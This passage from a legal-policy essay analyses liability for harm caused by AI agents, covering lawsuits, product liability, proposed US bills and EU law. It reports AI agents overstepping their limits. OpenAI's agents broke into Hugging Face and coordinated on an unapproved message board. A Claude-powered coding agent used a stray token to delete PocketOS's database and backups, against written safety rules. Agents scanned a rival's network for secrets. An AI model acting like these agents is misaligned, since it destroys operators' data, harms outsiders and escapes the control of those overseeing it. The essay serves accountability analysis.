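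The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations if it treated each misled customer separately. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and hand over any profits from the unlawful ones, which would hurt the company more.

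### Is software a product?

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it was not careless and meant no harm. The rule would not help Hugging Face much, because it applies to companies that supply products to others. OpenAI was testing its models in-house, and the one that drove the attack was a research prototype it never planned to release. The rule matters more for agents that people buy.

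Software companies have long argued that they provide a service or speech, not a product. A federal judge in Florida partly rejected that argument in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on the company's app. The judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

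The distinction should favor people harmed by agents. An agent that deletes a customer's files has not expressed an idea, so its maker would find it harder to argue that the complaint is about speech. But the ruling was preliminary and binds no other court. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, and the company then has to disprove it. Companies may have to disclose evidence, which matters because they usually hold the logs. They can also be liable for defects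 that arise after sale if they still control the product through updates, and they cannot exclude this liability by contract.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use for work. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the €2,000 cost of recovering them from the maker, but a small firm cannot use the directive if the agent deletes its customer records. Hugging Face could not use it either. The directive also excludes free open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

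A companion proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of these cases. It would have kept each country's negligence rules but let judges presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. A European firm that loses its records because of an AI agent therefore still depends on its own country's ordinary law and on its contract.

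### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Judge Powell refused in 1907 to class cars with dangerous animals. Three people at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, now propose something similar for AI. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes their "canine agentic framework", which they take from medieval English law. That law tolerated most dogs, controlled dangerous ones through their owners, put up with foxes and set out to exterminate wolves. The proposal sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

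| | Someone is accountable | No one clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people copy and modify |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that prioritizes emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

The owner of a Pomeranian or a pit bull pays for the harm it does, and the pit bull's owner also faces closer regulation. A fox's creator would pay only after deliberately releasing something malicious or being extremely careless. The scheme's main merit is that it separates accountability from danger. A government can often make someone accountable for an agent, for instance by requiring every agent to have a registered owner, even if it can do little to make the agent safer.

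The categories are harder to apply than they look. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents were more like a pit bull that has slipped its leash. Although they were out of control, they had an identifiable owner, which two plaintiffs have already sued. If courts treated such agents as wolves, a developer would have a stronger defense the more completely it lost control, and AB316 was meant to block that defense.

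Risk also depends on what the AI is used for. The same model might answer questions about library hours in one office and run payroll in another. New York City's chatbot, which the proposal uses as an example of a low-risk "Pomeranian," told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and fire people who reported sexual harassment. Workers whose bosses believed it could have lost income or their jobs.

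The old animal law made another distinction that may be more useful to courts. The keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable for injuries it caused, but the keeper of a normally tame animal was strictly liable only after learning that this particular animal was dangerous. Applied to AI agents, this rule would treat a developer more leniently for the first unexpected harm and hold it liable for later ones, however careful it had been. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission at least once before July.

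A lawsuit would not help people harmed by an AI agent that runs on unknown computers for nobody in particular, because they would have no identifiable person to sue. Medieval England dealt with wolves, which also had no owners, by killing them, but the people harmed by such an agent would still need an insurer or a public fund to compensate them.

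## Are AI developers moving the blame onto users and deployers?

Unlike in the Hugging Face attack, the developer, deployer and user of an AI agent are usually different people or companies, so a developer can argue that the harm came from what somebody else did with its model. The first prediction is that this argument will succeed, at least for a while.

### Breaking the terms of use

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had weakened its safeguards. OpenAI answered in November that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. It pointed out that its terms of use barred anyone under eighteen from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safety measures.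 It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Jaywalking rules gave drivers a similar defense, that the victim had broken a rule before the injury. But city councils passed those rules, while OpenAI wrote its own and did not verify users' ages. The defense may fail in court, because a manufacturer can usually rely on misuse only if it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT. OpenAI's point about the 100 warnings is stronger because it concerns how the product behaved, though the parents' complaint describes other replies that did the opposite. California's AB 316 does not affect these arguments, since it stops a company from blaming its AI but not from blaming the user.

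OpenAI has made a more ordinary argument in Florida, one that almost any company would make if a customer committed murder. A woman there alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

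Terms of use also limit how much a developer pays. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI told users not to treat its answers as their only source of truth, and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the previous year's fees. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 under the contract. Business customers also had to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued it over their use of the service.

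The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, objects to such contracts in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). It says developers push liability onto smaller businesses that can hardly test or fix the underlying model, and it proposes a state law that would void those clauses. Software companies were capping their liability long before AI, so the clauses alone are not evidence of a new strategy. Some developers have also taken on liability that they could have left with customers. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers whom copyright owners sued over AI output. Those promises removed an obstacle to sales, but they do not cover other losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records.

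### Who signed for it?

Companies can also make a person responsible for an AI's output by having them approve it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. OpenAI was not fined, which seems right, because a lawyer's signature already meant that somebody had checked the brief, and looking up a case takes minutes.

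Approval is a weaker safeguard when an agent asks for it often. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless. But if users refused dangerous requests no more often than harmless ones, 93 percent of dangerous actions would go ahead, each with a person's approval on record. The researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot provide that oversight and that requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable.

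The person who clicks "approve" can therefore become a moral crumple zone, like the safety driver in Tempe. Confirmation steps prevent some disasters, so a court should not treat them as merely a way for the developer to avoid blame. It could ask whether the reviewer had enough time and information to catch the mistake.

### Going rogue

News reports in 2026 often blamed the machine itself. The privacy group EPIC's *FTC AI Policy Statement Comment* (2026) cites a *New York Times* headline about the Hugging Face attack that described OpenAI's models as having gone "Rogue". People normally use the word for an employee or official who defies the people in charge. An employer with a rogue employee looks partly like a victim, and calling an AI agent rogue can make the company behind it look like one too.

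Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, promised at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman (Brinsa 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, people do not ask "what do we do about the tool?" (quoted by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*). He also said that companies had claimed to lose control of their systems, but audit trails later showed that the systems had followed instructions.

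Ferguson has a good point about excuses, but he is probably wrong about some of the facts. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face, and Anthropic judged its own models' behavior misaligned. Such behavior is a fault in the model, and people can miss it whether they think of the model as a mere tool or as a rebel.

Calling an agent a tool doesn't settle who should be responsible for what it does. Judge Powell considered the car a tool in 1907 and concluded that only the driver was to blame. Ferguson reasoned similarly about software in 2024, when, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's decision to penalize Rytr, a company whose AI writing service could generate fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson's view is that the maker of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use it to break the law. The FTC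 withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025. Applied to agents, Ferguson's view would excuse many developers and leave the user responsible.

Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC has opened an investigation into the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and into METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments. So Ferguson's objection to the word "rogue" may matter most as a warning that he will not accept that word from a company under investigation.

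Experiments partly support his concern. In three studies Minjoo Joo reported in 2024, people who saw an AI as having a humanlike mind blamed it more for wrongdoing and the company behind it less. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung studied people who chatted through software that suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants blamed the AI for some of it and blamed the other person less. These situations were mild compared with a break-in, and the researchers did not ask who should pay damages. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, about three-quarters of American voters said AI companies should be liable for harm from their technology.

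### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS in a test environment. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere (a company usually called Cursor too), and it was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a credential did not work, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file.

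The volume held both the live database and its backups, and Railway deleted all of it in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy until Railway restored the lost data from its own off-site backups, according to Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

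The founder, Jer Crane, blamed more than the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* has "goes rogue" in its headline but reports that Crane faulted Cursor, the Claude model and Railway. In his own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he blamed an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". He left out his own company, whose part was not small:

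| Who | What went wrong on their side | What would probably have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, deployer and user | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it; had no recent backup elsewhere | Keeping live credentials away from the agent |
| Cursor, toolmaker | Let the agent make a destructive request unsupervised | Asking a person before any deletion |
| Anthropic, model developer | Model guessed at a fix and broke written safety rules | A model that stops when it is unsure |
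| Railway, cloud provider | Token created for managing web addresses could delete live data; backups sat beside the originals | Narrower tokens, or a delay before deletion |

Any one of these four changes would probably have been enough, so each party can truthfully say that the loss would not have happened without the others. Comparing the precautions is a more useful way to divide the blame. PocketOS and Railway had precautions available that were inexpensive, familiar and certain to work, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a model that never guesses wrongly. Railway also knew what its tokens could do. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS had not realized this one could delete data, but notes that some details came from the chatbot's account and may be unreliable. A reasonable jury might put 40 percent of the fault on Railway,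 30 percent on PocketOS, and 15 percent each on Cursor and Anthropic.

Suppose PocketOS had never recovered the data and had lost $100,000. On those shares, the other three companies would owe it $70,000. But if it paid Railway $3,000 a year and Cursor $2,000, under contracts that capped damages at a year's fees, it could collect at most $5,000 from those two. If it had bought access to Claude through Cursor, it would have no contract with Anthropic and would have to sue for negligence, and courts often refuse such claims when the loss is only financial. PocketOS could end up with about 7 percent of the $70,000. This is probably the most common way deployers will bear the cost of AI mistakes, and it can happen even if nobody blames them.

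### Is a cloud provider like a road agency?

Railway's system worked as intended but left no room for error, much as a wide city street leaves little room for error by a speeding driver. In that respect, Railway resembles the builders of Gerritsen Avenue. The fifth prediction is that companies in this position will stay mostly shielded from liability.

A road agency is protected by immunity from lawsuits over its plans, while a cloud provider relies on contract terms and the rules about financial loss. Those terms and rules would not help the provider much if a deletion shut down a hospital's systems and injured a patient, who had never agreed to any terms. Cloud customers can also switch to a competitor, and software is quicker to change than a road. Railway's chief executive said within days that the agent had used an old command that lacked the delay built into the company's other tools,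 and that the company had since added one. New York City took much longer to study whether a narrower avenue would slow drivers down.

Crane also blamed Railway in his first public account, whereas road engineers went largely unnoticed for decades. Crane could identify Railway's role because he had a record of the deletion, which showed that no confirmation had been required. Families of people killed on wide streets have no comparable record of the engineer's design choice.

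So far, companies of this kind have often been the victims of AI agents, as Hugging Face was. In November 2026 an engineer at Railway itself admitted testing AI agents on a competing cloud platform, Primcloud. *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) reports that Primcloud's founder said the agents had looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network. No data was lost. These incidents don't contradict the fifth prediction, but they give it little support, because no seriously injured outsider has yet tested the shield.

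### Why users and deployers should pay for some of it

The Primcloud episode also shows why it would be wrong to hold the developer liable for every claim. A person, not the company that trained the model, chose to point agents at a competitor's systems. The case for making users and deployers pay for part of the harm rests mainly on what they know and control. Only PocketOS knew that the token was in that file, and only it could decide how much protection the data was worth. If Anthropic had to pay whenever a customer gave Claude too much access, customers would have less reason to limit access. Anthropic would have to restrict the model for everybody or raise its price, so careful customers would bear the consequences of other customers' carelessness.

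This argument supports holding deployers liable for choices they could understand. It is weaker when the danger lies in the model, which a small firm cannot inspect, or in an access token whose permissions the provider did not make clear. In Brinsa's example, a user who wants only a draft reply asks an agent to deal with a customer's complaint. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without asking. If the agent then reveals private information, the user has not been careless.

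Senator Josh Hawley has proposed a law that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But recklessness normally means knowingly running a serious risk. Crane did not know what the token could do, and Railway's design choice was poor but ordinary, so probably neither was reckless. For most accidents like the one at PocketOS, the contracts would still determine who paid.

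### Officials have mostly blamed developers

In the prominent disputes, regulators have mostly pursued developers, which counts against the first prediction. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints at about the same time (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states used the same lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, so the suits are closer to one decision than to eight. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI that same week, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. Most of these cases concern chatbots, and no jury has yet judged any of them.

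The Trump administration's position is harder to summarize. Its National Policy Framework, released on March 20, 2026, said that developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability (The Fulcrum, *Who’s Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*). By September, Treasury Secretary Bessent was urging Congress not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). He also called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

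The two positions are compatible if a criminal who uses a model is responsible for the crime and the developer is responsible for what its model does unprompted. They leave open who is responsible when a customer carelessly gives an agent a lawful task, as happened at PocketOS. This will probably be the most common case.

Bessent was partly attacking a request that nobody had made. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust laws, which restrict agreements between competitors, to allow conversations about safety. The waiver was unrelated to compensating victims. Bessent's complaint better fits OpenAI, which had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

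At the White House on September 29, AI executives signed a commitment that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The commitment does not include a promise to pay for harm. Former FTC chair Lina Khan dismissed it on television, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). A White House task force went a little further in October, telling companies to report incidents and fix any harm their models had done, as Stanciuc reports.

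The prediction is therefore doing badly in disputes that reach the news, but better in those that don't, where a small business absorbs the loss because its contract leaves it no practical choice. The comparison with cars may be misleading here. In 1905 the driver was both the obvious culprit and the easiest person to find, while in 2026 far more people have heard of OpenAI than of whichever business set up a particular agent.

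### A campaign or an ordinary defense?

Defendants blame other people, and OpenAI's lawyers would probably have been negligent not to raise misuse in the Raine case. Motordom went beyond defending lawsuits by telling the public that pedestrians caused most accidents, supplying the statistics and promoting a model law. AI companies have lobbied for limits on their liability, but no company or trade group appears to be arguing publicly that users cause most of the harm. The companies also disagree with one another about regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their own models were responsible for the summer's break-ins, something the carmakers' Chamber never did for cars.

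On this evidence, developers are mounting an ordinary legal defense and doing some ordinary lobbying. Several kinds of evidence would suggest a campaign to shift blame. Competing companies might begin using the same words about careless users at the same time, even where no lawsuit is pending. They might sponsor laws that punish users for failing to supervise an AI agent. Internal documents from the current suits might show that a company rejected a safer design and then added a warning to influence juries. A company that warns users to check an AI's work while advertising that they can leave the agent alone is in much the same position as Tesla was over the name "Autopilot".

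Incident reports may give the earliest sign of a shift in blame. Carmakers gained much of their influence in the 1920s by writing the form that reporters filled in after a crash. If AI companies report their own incidents, someone will have to decide what goes on the form. If it has a space for the user's instruction, but none for the permissions a cloud provider left open or the confirmation step a toolmaker left out, many incidents will be counted as user errors.

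## Will AI developers owe a duty to limit harm, as carmakers came to?

Even if users cause most mistakes, developers might still be liable for the severity of the damage, as carmakers came to be after the *Larsen* decision of 1968. The second prediction is that a similar duty will reach AI developers late, and that victims will have to prove a safer design was available. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research group, said it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

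### Crashworthy code

In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), the law professor Bryan Choi proposed extending the carmakers' duty to software that can physically hurt people, such as the software in self-driving cars and medical devices. Choi argues that nobody can make complex software free of errors. A program with only 64 on-off settings has about 18 billion billion combinations, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years. Courts therefore have no good standard for deciding whether a company should have prevented a particular error. Choi thinks making companies pay for every error would delay useful products without improving the code.

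Choi argues that courts should accept that code will fail and ask whether the company designed it to fail safely. Engineers call this kind of design fault tolerance. For example, an insulin pump might switch to a simple, well-tested mode when its main program malfunctions. It is much easier for a jury to judge whether the pump should have had such a mode than to judge millions of lines of code.

The idea also protects developers, who would be liable only for the harm that reasonable safeguards would have prevented, not for the error itself. It suits AI models even better than the software Choi had in mind, because developers train models instead of writing out their behavior and know less about which errors remain. But it doesn't help when the harm happens all at once. If an agent emails a patient's records to a stranger, nothing can limit the damage afterward, and a court would again have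 to ask whether the developer should have prevented the mistake.

### An agent's second collision

For an AI agent, the first collision is the mistake, such as misreading an instruction or guessing at a fix. The second is the damage the mistake does to files, money or other people's computers. Suppose an agent is buying office supplies with a company card. Because the payment page is slow, it wrongly concludes that its $500 order has failed and places it 40 times, which costs $20,000. With a spending limit of $1,000 a day, the same mistake would cost $1,000. Narrow permissions also limit the damage, and would have kept the PocketOS agent away from the live database.

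Logs and a working shutdown matter more when the harm builds up over time. A METR investigation into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If OpenAI had noticed the first few hundred messages and stopped the agents, the attack might have ended much sooner.

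A carmaker designs the whole car, but several companies control an agent's safeguards, as they did at PocketOS. A duty that applied only to the company that trained the model would often exclude the company that could have limited the damage most easily.

A victim could prove that a safer design existed by rerunning the task with a safeguard added, but she would need the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired by trial. She would also have to show that the safeguard was worth its cost, as the courts required in the Volkswagen microbus case. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a year and wrongly deletes something in 100 of them, at an average cost of $20,000, or $2 million a year. If the agent has to ask before permanent deletions, which come up in 50,000 tasks, and each answer takes 50 cents' worth of somebody's time, the safeguard costs $25,000 a year and is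 worth having even if it prevents only half the losses. If the agent has to ask before every action, and each task takes 20 actions, the safeguard costs $10 million, and people will probably stop reading the requests. On these numbers, a court should require the first design but not the second.

### Four questions for each proposal

Several bills would write some version of this duty into law. The most detailed is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. A year later, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. The fullest account of its terms is a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The Future of Life Institute has written two model bills for state legislatures. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat the most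 capable models as products. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes the other bill, which covers only disasters.

| | Who can sue? | Whom? | What must they prove? | Which defenses remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, groups of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Developers; deployers who alter or deliberately misuse the system, or whose developer cannot be made to pay | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Someone else's major change caused all the harm; no duty to warn of an obvious risk |
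| AI Agent Accountability Act | Federal and state attorneys general, and possibly victims | Developers and operators | That the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known the agent could hack, or that the operator knew it would recklessly do damage | Reasonable safeguards; no reason to know |
| Product liability model bill | Anyone with a claim under the state's product liability law | Developers, distributors and deployers | A defect, judged partly by whether a person could have stopped the model | Someone else's unforeseeable change caused the harm, which the developer must prove |
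| Catastrophic harm model bill | Victims and the attorney general | Developers of the most capable models | That the model caused a catastrophe | The harm was too small; for published models, nobody could reasonably have foreseen it |

A hypothetical case shows the differences. A landlord uses an AI agent to collect unpaid invoices. When an accountant's server rejects a request, the agent guesses the password, logs in and deletes her client files, all without being told to. She is self-employed, has never dealt with the agent's developer, and spends $80,000 rebuilding the files. In tests, the agent breaks in 20 times out of 100, but only once in 100 if the developer stops it from trying passwords it was not given.

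Under the AI LEAD Act, the accountant would have a good case against the developer. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so she would avoid the rules that usually block negligence claims for purely financial losses. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the developer could not argue that nobody had designed the agent to break in. Design claims under the bill require a reasonable alternative design unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", and the tests would show one. The landlord used the agent as its developer intended, so the court would have to dismiss the claim against the landlord as long as the developer was in the case and could pay.

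She would have more trouble if she had incorporated her practice. The bill lets "an individual" sue and separately defines "person" to include companies. Read literally, it doesn't let small businesses, including PocketOS, sue. This may be a drafting mistake, since the bill's headings refer to liability for harm to businesses.

A victim must also show that the safer design was available when the developer sold or distributed the system. That date could be hard to settle, because a car leaves the factory once, while a developer may update a model on its own servers every few weeks. Courts would have to decide whether each update counts as a new distribution. If it doesn't, a developer could ignore any safeguard that became practical after the first release.

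The Hawley and Murphy bill fits the break-in well. Developers routinely test how well their models can hack, so this one could hardly deny knowing that its agent might hack someone. The landlord had no idea and would owe nothing. But current hacking law bars victims from suing over negligent software design, which is close to what the bill would punish. Unless the bill also lets victims sue, the accountant might have to rely on prosecutors. The bill covers only hacking, so she would get nothing under it if the agent had merely overspent.

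Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act seems intended to help people like the accountant. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm. That answers the first two questions. On the third, victims would have to prove less than they do now. An outsider such as the accountant would clearly gain, but PocketOS might gain less because it was using the agent that deleted its data.

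Under the institute's product liability bill, the court would consider whether the landlord had a realistic chance to stop the agent. A stop button would not help the developer much if the break-in took two seconds. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for six years, and if any were missing, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. This is the closest any of these bills comes to Choi's idea. But the bill does not define harm, so the state's ordinary rule on financial losses would probably still apply. The accountant would have to argue that deleting her files had damaged her property.

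The institute's catastrophic harm bill would not help her. It applies only when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over twelve months. One flaw in a popular agent could conceivably cause $1 billion in damage, but it would take 12,500 losses like hers in a year.

### Should careful developers pay too?

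The AI LEAD Act also makes a developer strictly liable for a dangerous defect, even if it took "all possible care". The accountant would still have to prove that the agent was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The catastrophic harm bill removes the need to prove a defect, as courts have long done in blasting cases.

Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the main argument for strict liability. In a negligence case, the victim has to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. With a new technology, the most useful precaution may be one that nobody has tried, or simply a delay. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and $4 million of new safety research would halve that chance. The research would prevent $5 million in expected harm, which is more than it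 costs. If no court would call a company careless for skipping it, a developer liable only for negligence saves $4 million by not funding it. A strictly liable developer would pay for the research, because skipping it would add $5 million to its expected damages.

The Future of Life Institute also argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see" inside a laboratory. Plaintiffs in ordinary lawsuits can demand internal documents, but a small firm may not be able to afford to litigate for them. The institute's own product liability bill addresses this problem by penalizing missing records, so the argument supports record-keeping rules at least as strongly as it supports strict liability.

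Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, took a middle position at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wanted to let victims of AI cyberattacks sue under the hacking law, with strict liability only for death or serious physical injury. According to Roll Call, he also praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations.

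Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argues against strict liability on the grounds that the United States already tried it. In the mid-twentieth century, judges extended strict liability to ordinary products, expecting companies to compete on safety and insurers to spread the cost. Ball blames the wider expansion of liability for driving vaccine makers out of the American market, closing public recreation programs and raising doctors' malpractice premiums by 30 percent a year around 1980, while most injured people still lost their cases. Ball's recent example is the weedkiller Roundup. The Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer, but a San Francisco jury awarded a groundskeeper $289 million, which courts later cut to $21 million. Similar claims have cost its makers more than $10 billion.

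Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Malpractice cases are decided under negligence, so those premiums are evidence against generous damages more than against strict liability. The Roundup juries had to decide whether a chemical had caused a cancer, and a jury can get that wrong under any liability rule. The cause will usually be much clearer when an AI agent deletes a database, because the agent's actions are logged. Ball also acknowledges that the 1998 Restatement moved design cases back toward weighing risks against benefits, which makes the strict-liability route in the AI LEAD Act less radical than it sounds. Ball's point about novelty is harder to answer, because lawyers can always find something that a new product might have done differently, and nobody has enough accident data to show which complaints are serious.

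Smaller companies have particular reason to worry about the AI LEAD Act because it has no minimum company size, and its definition of an AI system includes software that makes predictions by any "algorithmic or computational methods". A spreadsheet that forecasts sales would seem to qualify. Deployers can also take on the developer's liability if a court cannot reach the developer or the developer is insolvent. If the landlord's agent had run on a model from a Chinese company that ignored the lawsuit, the landlord could owe the accountant the whole $80,000, and its right to recover the money from the developer would be hard to enforce.

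Developers of open models, by contrast, cannot control the copies that other people download. The catastrophic harm bill would make them liable for foreseeable disasters for five years after release. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, 葉 reports. The bill could have the same effect as a ban on a developer that earns nothing from a release. The institute can fairly reply that the developer, not the victims, chose to give up control. Limiting liability to foreseeable harm will not protect developers much, though. The security company Mindgard has already got Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, to produce dangerous information about terrorism and biological weapons, so a court could find many kinds of misuse foreseeable.

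Strict liability seems easier to defend for catastrophes than for losses like the accountant's. The important precautions against a catastrophe are the ones nobody has tried yet, while a known safeguard would have prevented her loss, and she could prove it.

### Safe harbors

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would create a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work. NBC News reports that the bill would not cover self-driving cars or protect developers who were reckless or deliberately did wrong. Lummis said the bill meant that professionals were "ultimately responsible" for their advice and decisions.

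If the accountant had used an AI system herself and given a client bad tax advice, the client could sue her but would probably have no claim against the developer. That is reasonable if she could have checked the answer, as the New York lawyers could have checked their citations. It is harder to justify if an AI agent files the return while she works on something else. Congress would then be writing the moral crumple zone into law, and a developer that had protected itself by publishing documents would have less reason to add a safeguard.

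### Would victims still be able to sue under state law?

The third prediction is that federal safety rules will bring a fight over whether they block state lawsuits. Congress has not passed general safety rules for AI, so the prediction can only be tested against drafts. The 1966 car safety law had a savings clause that preserved ordinary lawsuits, and the AI drafts differ in how clearly they do the same.

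Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans and report incidents, and federally licensed private verifiers would assess them. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and state laws on how people use AI. The accountant could therefore still sue for negligence, but California would lose its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

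If a state legislature passed the institute's product liability bill, developers would argue that it regulates development because it requires judges to examine developers' testing and control mechanisms. But if the state's judges arrived at the same rule themselves, as judges did with crashworthiness, the rule would be common law, which the draft would protect.

Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum for state protection into a maximum. He objected mainly to the loss of state legislation, not of lawsuits. Trahan released the CLAIM Act four months after releasing the House draft, so Trahan, at least, seems to want both fewer state rules and easier lawsuits.

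But a savings clause may not be enough. The 1966 Act had one, and Alexis Geier still lost her airbag case because a verdict for her would have conflicted with a federal goal. An AI developer could similarly argue that a jury must not condemn a safety plan that a licensed verifier had approved. Two Supreme Court decisions on medical products show that a statute's wording matters. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's lawsuit because Congress had barred states from adding requirements for medical devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), federal approval of a drug's label did not block a patient's lawsuit, because Congress had set no such limit for prescription drugs. Congress could mostly prevent this argument by stating plainly that passing a federal review is not a defense. The AI LEAD Act includes a version of this rule. It would treat compliance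 with safety rules only as evidence and let states adopt stronger protections.

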